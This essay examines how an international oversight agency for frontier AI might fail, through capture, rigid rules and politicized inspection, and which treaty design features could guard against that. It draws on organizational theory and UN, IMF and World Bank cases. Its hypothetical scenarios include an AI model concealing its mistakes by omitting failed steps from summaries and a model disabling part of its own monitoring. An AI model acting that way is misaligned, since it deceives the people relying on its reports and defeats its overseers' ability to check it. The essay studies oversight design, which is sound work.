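# How an international AI oversight body could fail, and which design features would protect it

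## What an international AI oversight body would do, and what would count as its failure

An international AI oversight body would let governments agree on safety limits for the most capable AI systems and check that developers keep to them. Policymakers call these systems frontier AI. They are general-purpose models that a small number of companies train in very large data centres. The usual argument for international oversight is that harm from a model may cross borders, and that a country which restrains only its own developers may just push the work abroad. In the autumn of 2026, heads of government, the UN Secretary-General and several hundred researchers called for international action along these lines. No worldwide organization yet has the power to inspect an AI developer.

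An international AI oversight body would have precedents in the agencies governments already run to monitor nuclear material, chemical plants, shipping and disease outbreaks. Some of those agencies have at times worked against their own purposes. Whether and how an AI agency would do the same depends a good deal on how governments set up such organizations.

### How governments build an international organization

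International oversight bodies begin with a treaty, which may be called a statute, a constitution or an agreement. It sets out the organization's purpose, organs and powers. A government that signs the treaty only declares an intention. The treaty binds a state once that state ratifies it, usually after a vote in parliament, and takes effect when enough states have ratified. The wait varies. Governments adopted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in October 1956, and it took effect the following July. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, needed 65 ratifications, and took effect in April 1997.

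The states that join, called member states, all meet in a conference or assembly, typically once a year. Nearly 200 governments are too many to run an organization from week to week, so they choose a smaller board or council from among themselves. Both are governing bodies, and the people who sit on them are mostly diplomats with instructions from their governments. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general, does the daily work. Its staff are supposed to serve the organization and take orders from no single government. A technical secretariat also does the measuring, inspecting or analysis.

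Members pay for all this through assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues set by a formula based mostly on national income. Many organizations also rely on voluntary contributions, which donors often earmark for a purpose they choose.

An international inspector has no general right to enter a country. The government has to consent, normally in the treaty, and the inspector may look only at what the treaty opens to inspection. Companies are not parties to the treaty, so each state has to pass its own laws requiring its companies to admit inspectors. This matters more for AI than it did for most earlier subjects of international oversight, because almost everything worth inspecting in AI (the models, the training records, the chips) belongs to companies.

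### What governments have proposed and what exists

The most direct official proposal came on 21 September 2026, when the office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries had signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The list that day included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

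The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. Stanciuc describes the second of these tasks as verifying compliance, which is much stronger. An institution that verifies compliance sends its own people to check, while one that enables verification might only approve test methods and train national evaluators. In October some 400 researchers went further and called for a body to enforce safety standards, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

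At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should produce common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and safeguards to match. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where he said trust came from holding the makers to account. A "framework" could still mean anything from a treaty with inspectors to a shared form for reporting accidents. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to the UN's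 own report, carried by allAfrica (2026), so he will not be there to press for the stronger version.

In a separate British plan, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). They would do so through a Manchester Compact covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the summit dates as 27 and 28 November, days after Guterres's year runs out. The G20 has no permanent staff, so somebody else would have to carry out any checks its leaders agreed on.

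*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two new UN bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit. It presented its first report in July 2026, and its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the panel's evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all 193 UN members with companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027, but so far has no mandate to meet after that. Neither body can make rules or inspect anyone, and neither can the AI for Good Global Commission, which was launched in July 2026 under the UN's telecommunication agency and whose members include heads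 of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

China has gone furthest towards setting up an organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in that city (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also describes a signed treaty for an intergovernmental body. It is unclear whether enough of the 29 have ratified the treaty to bring it into force. The organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but Xinhua mentions no power to inspect.

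These projects compete, but countries don't divide neatly between them. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September call, and has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supply. A harder obstacle is that two countries hold most of the computing power. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An oversight body without those two members would have little to oversee. In June 2026 the United States set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the order behind it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

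### Blueprints from researchers

Researchers have worked on the design of such a body since at least 2023. Early work distinguished several jobs that need not all belong to one organization: building expert consensus, setting standards and perhaps monitoring compliance with them, widening access to the technology, and running joint research on safety. The UN panel has since taken up consensus-building, and the Shanghai organization seems closest to working on access. No organization has yet taken on setting standards and monitoring compliance, which is the job the September signatories had in mind.

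Proposals differ over what the agency should oversee. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. Member states would enforce certification by refusing imports whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could also deny that country specialized chips. International staff would seldom need to enter a laboratory, but the system would depend on national regulators, who may favor their own country's leading AI companies.

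*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals made since 2023, ends by proposing a treaty with a compute threshold, so that its rules apply only to AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Developers of those models would face audits of their models, security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public testing bodies that several governments have set up, would oversee the audits and could pause development that looked too dangerous. Authority would lie with this network of national bodies rather than a single secretariat.

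The most intrusive of these designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop a technology that the other two would supervise. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training, again using compute thresholds, and ban some lines of research. Because the parties would not trust each other, the draft relies heavily on tracking AI chips and verifying what their owners do with them. Inspectors' errors would do more harm under this plan than under the others, because a missed data centre could defeat the whole agreement and a false accusation could set two nuclear powers against each other.

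### The example agency

It is hard to say how an oversight body would fail without knowing what organs it has. We will therefore assume that governments create the agency described below, which we call the example agency.

Nearly every state belongs to the agency, including the United States and China. A board of 35 member states, the same size as the IAEA's, directs it, and its technical secretariat has its own inspectors. The agency may set thresholds of computing power or capability above which its rules apply, inspect developers and data centres, and report breaches to its members. It cannot fine a company or switch off a machine, so only governments can impose penalties. Its only mission under the treaty is to establish whether developers of frontier AI are keeping within the agreed safety limits, and to make it known when they are not.

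Four design choices are unsettled because the theories of failure conflict on them: who pays for the agency, how the board votes, where the inspectors come from, and how far they may interpret what they find.

Even this basic design could cause trouble. If the United States and China each have a board seat, the other 33 seats belong to countries that together hold roughly a tenth of the computing power in question. Most board members would vote on inspections that would never take place in their own countries, while the United States and China would undergo nearly all of them. The IAEA's founders expected inspection sites to be spread more widely.

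### Three ways to fail

An oversight body is captured when it serves the narrow interest of one state or one industry instead of its mission. Capture by a state and capture by an industry need different evidence, so it always matters which one is involved. The example agency would be captured by a state if it set its threshold just above the largest models made by companies from the state that contributes most to its budget. Adopting a safety test that the leading developers had written and already knew they could pass would be capture by an industry.

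Rule-bound rigidity means continuing to apply rules after they have stopped serving their purpose. For example, the agency's inspectors might keep counting the operations used in training, accurately and at great expense, years after developers had learned to build equally dangerous models with far fewer. This can happen in an agency full of honest people, and it is harder to spot than capture because there may be no beneficiary to look for.

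Inspection is politicized when its targets, methods or findings depend on who is being inspected or who stands to benefit, rather than on the evidence. For example, two data centres might have the same unexplained gap in their records, but inspectors visit only the one whose government has few allies on the board. A captured agency will probably inspect this way. An agency that nobody controls can do it too, if rival blocs trade one inspection for another case by case.

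All three are forms of dysfunction, meaning behaviour that undermines an organization's own stated objectives. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore judged dysfunction against the organization's publicly declared mission because almost anything an organization does will suit somebody. Without a fixed standard, an observer can always describe a failure as a success for whoever benefited.

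The example agency could easily fail at its mission while pleasing its members. Xinhua reported that participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of processors to give countries a basic level of computing power. If the agency ran these pools well but never caught a developer breaching the treaty, it would have failed by the treaty's standard. Dozens of governments would still have good reason to vote for its next budget. A country with leading AI companies might be even happier, since its firms could advertise a clean record from an international inspector. With its members' support, the agency's failure might continue for decades.

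Judging an agency against its mission has weaknesses. Governments write missions that everyone can sign, and a mission that is vague enough is nearly impossible to fail. Little conduct would plainly contradict "beneficial, safe and fair", for example. Governments may also want different things from the start. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. An agency founded on both aims could excuse neglecting one by pointing to its work on the other. The example agency therefore has a single mission, narrower than real negotiators would probably agree on.

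Judging a body by its mission also means that some disappointments don't count as failures. The UN's scientific panel does not fail when it declines to recommend policy, because that is not its task. If the example agency's treaty gave inspectors no access to a certain kind of site, and a developer hid a model there, the fault would lie with the governments that wrote the treaty. The agency itself would fail if its staff had the right to inspect the site but didn't, or if they inspected it and didn't report what they found.

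### Where the causes might lie

The same failure can have different causes. Barnett and Finnemore sorted the possible causes in two ways. A cause may lie inside the organization, among its staff, or outside it, among governments and others who act on it. It may also be material (money, jobs and power) or cultural (habits, beliefs and what people think proper). Each of the four combinations suggests a different reason why the example agency might still be using a compute threshold it ought to have replaced three years ago.

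| | Material causes | Cultural causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the agency** | The department that counts operations defends the rule because its budget and posts depend on it. | The staff have counted operations for so long that they have come to treat the count as safety itself. |
| **Outside the agency** | A government whose companies train just under the threshold blocks every attempt to lower it. | Governments and the public expect a serious agency to have a firm numerical limit, so it keeps one. |

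Barnett and Finnemore's explanation belongs at the top right. They reserved the word pathology for dysfunction that grows out of an organization's bureaucratic culture, and described five mechanisms that produce it. The view that officials escape their governments' control fits mostly at the top left, since it assumes that staff have interests of their own and the means to pursue them. The view that governments misuse the bodies they create belongs at the bottom left. The view that companies would capture their inspector mostly belongs there too, although an inspector who spent ten years at an AI company may bring its outlook along, which would make the cause partly cultural and internal. None of the four explanations belongs at the bottom right. Sociologists have argued, however, that organizations often copy forms that are widely considered respectable, whether or not they work, and an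 AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA could be suspected of doing the same.

A designer who misidentifies the cause of a failure can make it worse. Closer supervision by governments is a sensible response to a department that is protecting its budget, but if the real obstacle is a government protecting its companies, closer supervision gives that government more control over the body.

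## The view that bureaucracy itself produces the failures

An oversight agency could fail even if its staff were honest and governments left it alone. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, traced many failures to habits that any large bureaucracy forms. They take a constructivist approach to international relations, which considers how shared ideas and rules shape what people want, and not only people's money and power. Their 2004 book, *Rules for the World*, extended the argument with longer studies of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the UN refugee agency, and the UN Secretariat during the genocide in Rwanda.

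Barnett and Finnemore argued that international organizations kept producing self-defeating results and that governments rarely punished them for it, let alone shut them down. They thought this record contradicted what many theorists of cooperation assumed in the 1990s, that governments set up organizations because they are useful and would abandon any that stopped being useful. On that assumption, an organization that survives must be doing its job.

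### Where a bureaucracy gets its authority

The argument starts from Max Weber, the German sociologist who studied the growth of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. In earlier societies, people obeyed a ruler because of their personal gifts or inherited position. Weber argued that in a modern office people obey the rules, and obey the official only as the person whose job is to apply them. He called this rational-legal authority, and it explains why people accept a rule from a stranger they would otherwise ignore.

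Expertise is the other source of a bureaucracy's authority. A minister who wants a new policy usually has to ask officials which policies are possible, so the officials shape decisions that they are formally only supposed to carry out. Barnett and Finnemore give the World Bank as an example. It influenced development policy far more than its share of aid money would suggest, because for decades it employed many of the most respected experts in the field and presented their advice as technical and neutral.

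An organization with this kind of authority can also decide how things are classified. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, uses a definition of "refugee" that helps decide the fate of thousands of people. The example agency would have a similar power. Its treaty might cover "frontier models" and "serious incidents", but its staff would have to decide which models and incidents qualify. After a few years, governments and journalists would probably use the agency's definitions without thinking about them, and a model it classed as ordinary would get little attention.

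But rules and expertise can both work against the mission. Although rules allow hundreds of inspectors to act consistently, people who follow them every day may lose sight of why they exist. Specialists know one subject well and often interpret other problems in its terms. Barnett and Finnemore argue that these habits become a culture, and that this culture affects what staff value as well as what they notice. Principal-agent theorists, by contrast, assume that officials already have interests of their own, such as a bigger budget, and study how governments can control them.

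Barnett and Finnemore describe five mechanisms by which such a culture can defeat an organization's purpose. They expect three of them to a limited degree in any bureaucracy: procedures that become goals, formulas that ignore local circumstances, and exceptions that become routine. The other two, insulation from outside criticism and conflict between internal cultures, depend more on the particular organization.

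### Procedures that become goals

Weber saw that procedures could become ends in themselves, a process that Barnett and Finnemore call the irrationality of rationalization. An organization should choose procedures that suit its mission, but one that is comfortable with its existing rules may instead narrow its mission to what those rules can achieve.

Their main example is the elections the UN held in countries recovering from war. Elections were one of several tools for building a stable, peaceful and reasonably just government. But an election, unlike peace, has a date and a result, and holding one came to signal that a mission had succeeded and could end. UN officials held elections even when the evidence suggested it was too early, as many of them acknowledged. In Bosnia the vote ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.

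In the example agency, a completed test might play the part of the election. Suppose inspectors examine every new model with a standard set of tests lasting six weeks, and the agency tells its board each year how many examinations it finished. A developer then submits a system in which thousands of copies of one model work together on long projects, but the tests cover only one copy at a time. An inspector asks for four more months to study how the copies behave as a group. The database has no field for such a study, and the examination would still be unfinished when the annual figures are due, so her manager tells her to run the standard tests. The system passes, and the agency reports that it finished every examination on time, although it never studied the group behavior that made this system worrying.

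### Formulas that ignore local circumstances

When several Asian currencies collapsed in the late 1990s, the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, called for budget cuts and high interest rates. It had prescribed roughly the same policies in Latin America. But the Asian governments had not been overspending, so austerity did little to reassure investors, and the IMF later admitted that it had made matters worse. Barnett and Finnemore see this as a case of bureaucratic universalism. A body that works in many countries needs general categories, and its staff come to assume that their general knowledge applies in each one.

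Staff also carry their assumptions from one posting to the next. As UN envoy in Cambodia, Yasushi Akashi had some success by staying neutral and avoiding force. He then became the UN's special representative in the former Yugoslavia and kept to the same principles. Critics argue that Bosnia was a different kind of war, and that force there would probably have protected the safe havens, where the UN had promised civilians safety.

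The example agency could make this mistake with its first inspection manual. It might base the manual on visits to companies that keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. The manual would tell inspectors to read the company's logs of customer use and check how quickly it cuts off people who misuse the model. Later, the inspectors might visit a developer that publishes its models for anyone to download. Users run these models on their own machines, so there are no logs to read, and nobody can cut off users or recall the models. The inspectors would write "not applicable" in that part of the form, and the software that totals the forms would count it as a section with no problems. These models would then have the cleanest records at the agency.

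But the oversight body could not simply abandon general rules. If inspectors adapted their methods to each country, a government that got a tougher inspection would call it politicized, and might be right. The best compromise is probably to ask the same questions everywhere (who could misuse this model, and who would notice?) but accept different kinds of evidence in answer.

### Exceptions that become routine

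On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA had come to launch with seals it knew to be imperfect. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made that judgement easier to repeat. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

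Barnett and Finnemore adopted the idea that an organization's exceptions to its own rules can become routine. The organization first bends a rule knowingly, after weighing the risk. The exception recurs until it is normal practice, and people who join later may never learn that anyone once thought it dangerous. Their example is how UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, handled the return of refugees to their home countries. Before 1980 the agency regarded return as one of three lasting solutions, alongside settlement in the host country and asylum in a third country. Return had to be safe and voluntary, because refugee law forbids sending people back to danger. In its manuals and resolutions over the following years, the agency began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as building peace in the country the refugees had fled. Each step was small, but more refugees ended up going home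 against their will.

The same could happen with the example agency's deadlines. Its rules might require a developer, before releasing a model, to finish testing whether it can help design biological weapons. In the agency's second year, a fire closes the only approved laboratory two weeks before a planned release. The chief inspector grants a 21-day waiver on condition that the company limits access to a few hundred known customers until the results arrive, and the model then passes the test.

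The next year three other companies ask for the same treatment, and a helpful official turns the waiver letter into a form. The form has a box for the new deadline but none for the limit on customers, so the limit disappears. By the sixth year the chief inspector and the helpful official have both left. New staff learn that companies can get approval by testing before release or after it, and that most choose to test after because it is faster. Then a model fails its test after 19 days in public use, when millions of people have already had access to it.

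Nobody in this story decided to weaken the rule. Staff probably felt safer each year because every late test had come back clean. But those results came from earlier, less capable models and were poor evidence about the next one.

### Insulation from outside criticism

In 1990 the anthropologist James Ferguson published a study of the World Bank's work in Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. He found that the Bank's description of the country bore little resemblance to what historians, geographers and demographers knew about it. The Bank described a traditional farming society that the modern economy had barely reached, although many of its men had long worked in South African mines. Ferguson thought poor scholarship was only part of the explanation. The problems the Bank described were exactly those it knew how to solve, and the projects based on its description mostly failed.

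Barnett and Finnemore call this insulation and give two causes. First, a profession teaches its members what to care about as well as what to know, so an office full of economists will tend to notice what economists are trained to notice. Second, an organization whose success is hard to measure faces little pressure to correct itself. Some organizations go further and keep criticism out. After the UN's failed intervention in Somalia, according to one observer they cite, the conferences on lessons learned were set up so that nothing damaging to the UN could emerge.

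Most of the example agency's analysts might be machine-learning engineers, who see a danger as something a model does in a test that another engineer can repeat. Hospitals and banks begin to report that a widely used model hides its own mistakes, for instance by leaving a failed step out of its summary of a task. The agency's incident form requires the exact input that produced the behaviour, which a hospital administrator cannot supply. The analysts are not trying to suppress these reports, but they do not recognise them as evidence, so they file several hundred as incomplete. The annual review then lists no confirmed cases of deception.

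### Departments that disagree about the mission

Large organizations contain several cultures that can pull policy in opposite directions. Barnett and Finnemore call this cultural contestation. Each side believes it is defending the mission, unlike in a quarrel over budgets.

In Bosnia, many UN officials thought that the organization's authority rested on neutrality, while its relief agencies believed above all in helping people in need. The Security Council had authorized "all necessary means" to deliver aid and protect civilians in the safe havens, but using force for those purposes would have meant taking sides. The UN tried to honour both principles, adopted a series of contradictory policies, and protected too few people. UNHCR has a similar but quieter conflict. Its lawyers insist on refugees' rights, while its regional offices will sometimes accept a risky return if it might help a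 peace agreement or satisfy a member government.

Such a split could occur even in the example agency, which has a single mission. Its testing department learns a lot from engineers at AI companies who talk to it in confidence. Its inspection department thinks that evidence of a breach belongs in a case file. One day an engineer tells the testers that a new model switched off part of its monitoring during an internal trial. The inspectors demand the records, and the testers reply that no engineer will ever confide in them again if they hand these over. The director-general settles the dispute by giving the inspectors a summary without the company's name. The inspectors cannot open a case from the summary, but the company hears about it and tells its engineers to stop talking to the agency. The agency is now worse at finding breaches, even though both departments acted on reasonable ideas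 about how to find them.

### How the example agency scores

Barnett and Finnemore name three conditions that make these mechanisms worse: a vague mission, weak feedback and strong professionalism. The example agency does fairly well on the first, because its single mission is much clearer than anything in the UN Charter. But there would still be some vagueness in the safety limits that developers have to keep. If a limit said "No model may give substantial help in building a biological weapon", for example, two inspectors could disagree about what counts as "substantial".

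The agency would get very poor feedback on its performance, because the events it exists to prevent are rare. Suppose a good agency would hold the risk of an AI catastrophe to 1% a year and a useless one would leave it at 2%. The chance of ten quiet years would be about 90% under the good agency and 82% under the useless one. An observer who initially thought the agency equally likely to be good or useless would, after those ten years, be only about 53% confident that it was good. These numbers are invented, and a bigger difference between the agencies would show up sooner. But even if the useless agency left the risk at 10% a year, a quiet decade would raise the observer's confidence only to 72%. Meanwhile, ten years of apparent success would have reinforced the staff's habits. Limiting inspections to sites that governments had declared would weaken the feedback further, because inspectors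 would seldom find out what they had missed.

Professionalism would also put the agency at risk. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and many of them have had similar training and worked for the same few employers. They would bring shared ideas about which risks are serious and what counts as proof. The agency would need these people, so it could not avoid this condition, just as it could not avoid weak feedback. The governments that write the treaty would fully control only the agency's mission.

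### How well the argument holds up

Barnett and Finnemore argue that bureaucratic culture makes failure more likely, not certain. They call the link between their mechanisms and actual failure "probabilistic, not deterministic". They also wrote in 1999 that they knew of no study of normalized deviance in an international organization, and offered refugee returns as one example that came to mind. Their book looked at those returns more closely, but they involve only one agency. The story of the late safety tests therefore rests mainly on Vaughan's findings from inside a national space programme.

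A more damaging criticism is that the theory explains failures after they happen but does not predict which organizations will fail. Gutner and Thompson (2010) argue in *The politics of IO performance* that Barnett and Finnemore do little to explain why some organizations behave pathologically while others do not. They add that the account plays down pressure from powerful governments, and that some organizations have hardly any bureaucracy that could cause failures. Lall argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* that the theory does not explain why only some organizations become independent enough to misbehave, and that researchers had tested it only on one organization at a time.

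The three UN food agencies in Rome illustrate the problem. The World Food Programme, the International Fund for Agricultural Development and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) all work on food security, include nearly every state and have boards whose members serve three-year terms. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, averaged donor governments' ratings of 54 international institutions. The Fund came 9th and the Programme 11th, but the FAO came 44th. All three are bureaucracies, so bureaucracy in general cannot be what separates them. (Lall's own answer is that the better performers had more freedom from governments.)

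The cases in the 1999 article also raise doubts about the theory. Akashi's neutrality worked tolerably in Cambodia and failed in Bosnia, so knowing the UN's culture would not have let anyone predict which mission would fail. The article uses Bosnia as evidence for three different mechanisms: the premature election, the misplaced neutrality and the clash between neutrality and relief. The theory treats both clinging to a rule and gradually relaxing it as pathologies. With categories this flexible, it is hard to think of a failure that would not fit one of them. The doctoral thesis *The World Bank's Public Sector Management and Governance Agenda* objects that organizational culture, the main explanation in this school of research, is difficult to define or describe.

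Defenders of the theory can point to its three conditions, which an observer can check before anything goes wrong. The food agencies partly fit them. The World Food Programme delivers food, and its staff soon find out when a convoy does not arrive, whereas much of the FAO's work is advice and statistics, whose effects are harder to see. The Fund fits less well. It finances rural projects that take years to show results, yet it scored highest of the three. Three agencies are too few to settle the question, and donors' ratings partly reflect what donors want. But the conditions make the theory testable in principle, and an agency with almost no feedback is in a dangerous position whether or not the theory is right.

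Barnett and Finnemore themselves said that outside pressure from governments can override an organization's culture or help to create a bad one. Later research on the World Bank has mostly agreed. Weaver's *Hypocrisy Trap* (2009) draws on several years of field research to explain the Bank's "organized hypocrisy", a persistent gap between what it says, decides and does. Weaver looked closely at the Bank's anti-corruption campaign and at a reorganization called the Strategic Compact. The gap came from tensions both inside and outside the Bank, and was hard to close even when its exposure threatened the Bank's legitimacy.

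The example agency could fall into a similar pattern. If Washington and Beijing each wanted strict inspection of the other's companies and lenient treatment of their own, the secretariat might announce strict standards and apply them loosely, which would satisfy both governments for a while. New inspectors would learn from older colleagues which findings to write up and which to discuss by phone, and the practice could continue after the original dispute had ended.

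The best evidence that culture has an effect of its own comes from the Bank's early lending. The Bank had the authority to make "program loans", which support a country's general finances rather than a particular dam or road. It made some in its first years, then stopped for a long time even though it still had the authority. *Organizational change 'from within'* attributes this largely to a "project-oriented culture" among the staff, who came to see such loans as improper.

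Culture can be hard to tell apart from ordinary self-interest, however. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, described a "culture of loan approval" at the Bank in *CSIS Study Critical Of World Bank, Other Development Banks*, but it also reported that the managers gaining power were those under the most pressure to approve loans quickly. If staff approve loans because their bosses want them to, no special culture is needed to explain it. One way to separate the two is to change the incentives and see how fast behaviour follows. Researchers were able to watch a large reform of this kind in the Strategic Compact. *Our poverty is a world full of dreams* concludes that outside pressure triggered the reform, while the Bank's culture slowed it and steered it along familiar lines. *Bridging the Rationalist-Constructivist Divide* (Nielson, Tierney and Weaver, 2006) also draws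 on both kinds of theory to explain how the Bank reforms.

Culture is therefore a real cause of failure, though probably rarely the only one. But much of the evidence comes from a single institution that mainly lends money. An inspectorate has less reason to push projects through and more reason to fear embarrassment, so its bad habits may well be different from a lender's.

### Designing against bad habits

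An inspectorate needs rules and specialists, so designers who accept the theory should work on the conditions that make these dangerous, beginning with the mission. The treaty should give the inspectorate a single purpose and leave the method out of it. If the mission is to "find breaches of the safety limits", the inspectorate can change its tests when they stop working. A mission to "administer the safety tests" would treat the method as the purpose from the start.

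Feedback needs the most work, and the agency should not be left to evaluate its own performance. Gutner and Thompson point out that staff have an interest in justifying past decisions, that organizations competing for money want to look good, and that managers prefer to measure whatever is easy to measure. Malik and Stone studied the World Bank's completion reports on projects from 1994 to 2013 and found inflated evaluations where very large multinational companies had worked as contractors, although those projects performed no better than others. They read this as evidence that companies lobbied and Bank staff colluded.

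Evaluators of the example agency should therefore have their own budget and access to the original case files, including reports that analysts set aside as incomplete. They should also test whether inspectors notice planted violations, for example by working with a developer to falsify the records of a training run or hide a forbidden capability in a model. The share of planted violations that inspectors caught would be better evidence of the agency's performance than a decade without disasters.

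The usual remedy for a narrow professional outlook is to hire people from other professions. The agency could employ accident investigators, auditors, biologists and people who have run hospitals alongside its engineers. Experience at the World Bank suggests that this can change an organization. *Internal Dynamics as Drivers of Change in International Organizations* (2023) uses the rebuilding of the Bank's economics department to show how professional groups and internal units can reshape its work. But hiring other professions is not enough if they have little influence. In *Why Culture Matters in International Institutions*, Sarfaty uses the Bank's culture to explain why human rights remained marginal there.

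However, Barnett and Finnemore's own account implies that more professions will bring more conflict between their cultures. Mixing professions within each inspection team should do less harm than giving each its own department, since a team has to agree on one report.

In *On the Agency and Pathology of International Organizations*, Salomons (2022), who worked in the UN system for 27 years, recommends moving staff between functions and locations to give them perspective, and urges organizations to admit weakness and failure. But rotation also removes the people who remember why a rule exists, which is how the late safety test became normal. If the agency rotates its staff, each waiver should expire on a fixed date, and anyone who wants to renew it should first have to read the original reasons and explain in writing why they still apply.

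## The view that officials escape their governments' control

An agency can also fail because its staff want something other than what governments hired them to do, and nobody watches them closely enough to stop them. Economists developed this idea, called principal-agent theory, to explain why hired managers sometimes neglect the interests of a company's owners. Political scientists then applied it to legislatures and government offices, and later to international organizations. The principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. For the example agency, the principal would be its member states.

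*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) sets out the main version of the theory for international organizations. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal must be able to take back. Some critics describe international organizations as out of control, and others as obedient tools of the rich countries. Hawkins and his co-authors think that each description fits some organizations, and that governments can control an international body about as well as they control a national one.

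### Why governments take the risk

If agents are hard to control, governments need a good reason to use them. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, name centralization and independence as the two properties that make formal organizations useful. The example agency would need both. A single inspectorate would cost less than 190 national ones inspecting the same data centres. It would also have to be independent, because neither China nor the United States would believe the other's inspectors if they cleared one of their own country's models.

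Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states design institutions to serve their own goals, so the design should follow from the problem. They expect governments to centralize more work when they are unsure what other governments are doing, when they know little about the subject, when many countries are involved, and when cheating is tempting. Frontier AI meets all four conditions. A central body that collects information can be useful even if it has no power to punish. The International Coffee Organization, for example, collected importing countries' reports of the coffee they received, which showed what exporters had shipped. An AI agency could compare chip makers' sales records with the data centres that governments declare.

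But Koremenos and colleagues also expect governments to worry that an agency will waste money and, above all, that it will expand its authority over time. They expect each member to have less control as membership grows, too. They offered these conjectures for others to test, and they assumed that governments design the agency. In practice, international officials regularly help to design new organizations. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) finds that these officials sometimes gain more say over the design even when they openly oppose what states want. If UN staff drafted the example agency's treaty, they might well give the secretariat a long-term budget and a director-general who is hard to dismiss.

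### What governments cannot see

An agent has hidden information when it knows something that its principal does not. An inspector may know, for instance, that the agency's standard test stopped separating dangerous models from safe ones a year ago. Hidden action is what the agent does that its principal does not see. The same inspector might read a company's logs for one afternoon and then sign a report describing a four-day visit.

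Both make agency slack possible, meaning action by the agent that the principal does not want. Hawkins and his co-authors distinguish two forms, shirking and slippage. An agent shirks when it makes too little effort, like the inspector who left early. Slippage occurs when the agent works hard but moves policy towards its own preferences. For example, if the safety limits ruled out "substantial" help in building a biological weapon, inspectors who thought this limit too loose might read "substantial" as "any" and hold up models that governments had meant to allow.

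Slippage of this kind could even make the world safer. Slack is behavior that goes against the governments' wishes, while dysfunction is behavior that goes against the organization's mission. The two usually overlap, but when governments privately want a weak inspection, an inspector who does the job honestly is slacking. This case poses no special problem for principal-agent theory, but anyone who uses the theory to design an oversight body should remember that an agency may obey its governments and still fail its mission.

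### The tools of control

Governments can first limit officials' discretion by making the mandate specific. Hawkins and colleagues compare a commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill with one who orders a frontal assault on it at noon. The second lieutenant has less discretion, and so less room to depart from what the commander wants. The example agency's treaty could list every test that inspectors must run, but that would also stop them from replacing a test that no longer worked, which is how rule-bound rigidity starts.

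The board could also screen candidates for chief inspector by interviewing them, asking what shares they own and reading what they have written about AI risk. Screening is fairly cheap and reveals some of what candidates would otherwise keep to themselves, but their aims can change once they have the job.

Once the agency is working, governments can require reports and send auditors. Researchers call such regular checks "police patrols". For example, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit evaluates 28 UN bodies. But auditors are also agents and may shirk too.

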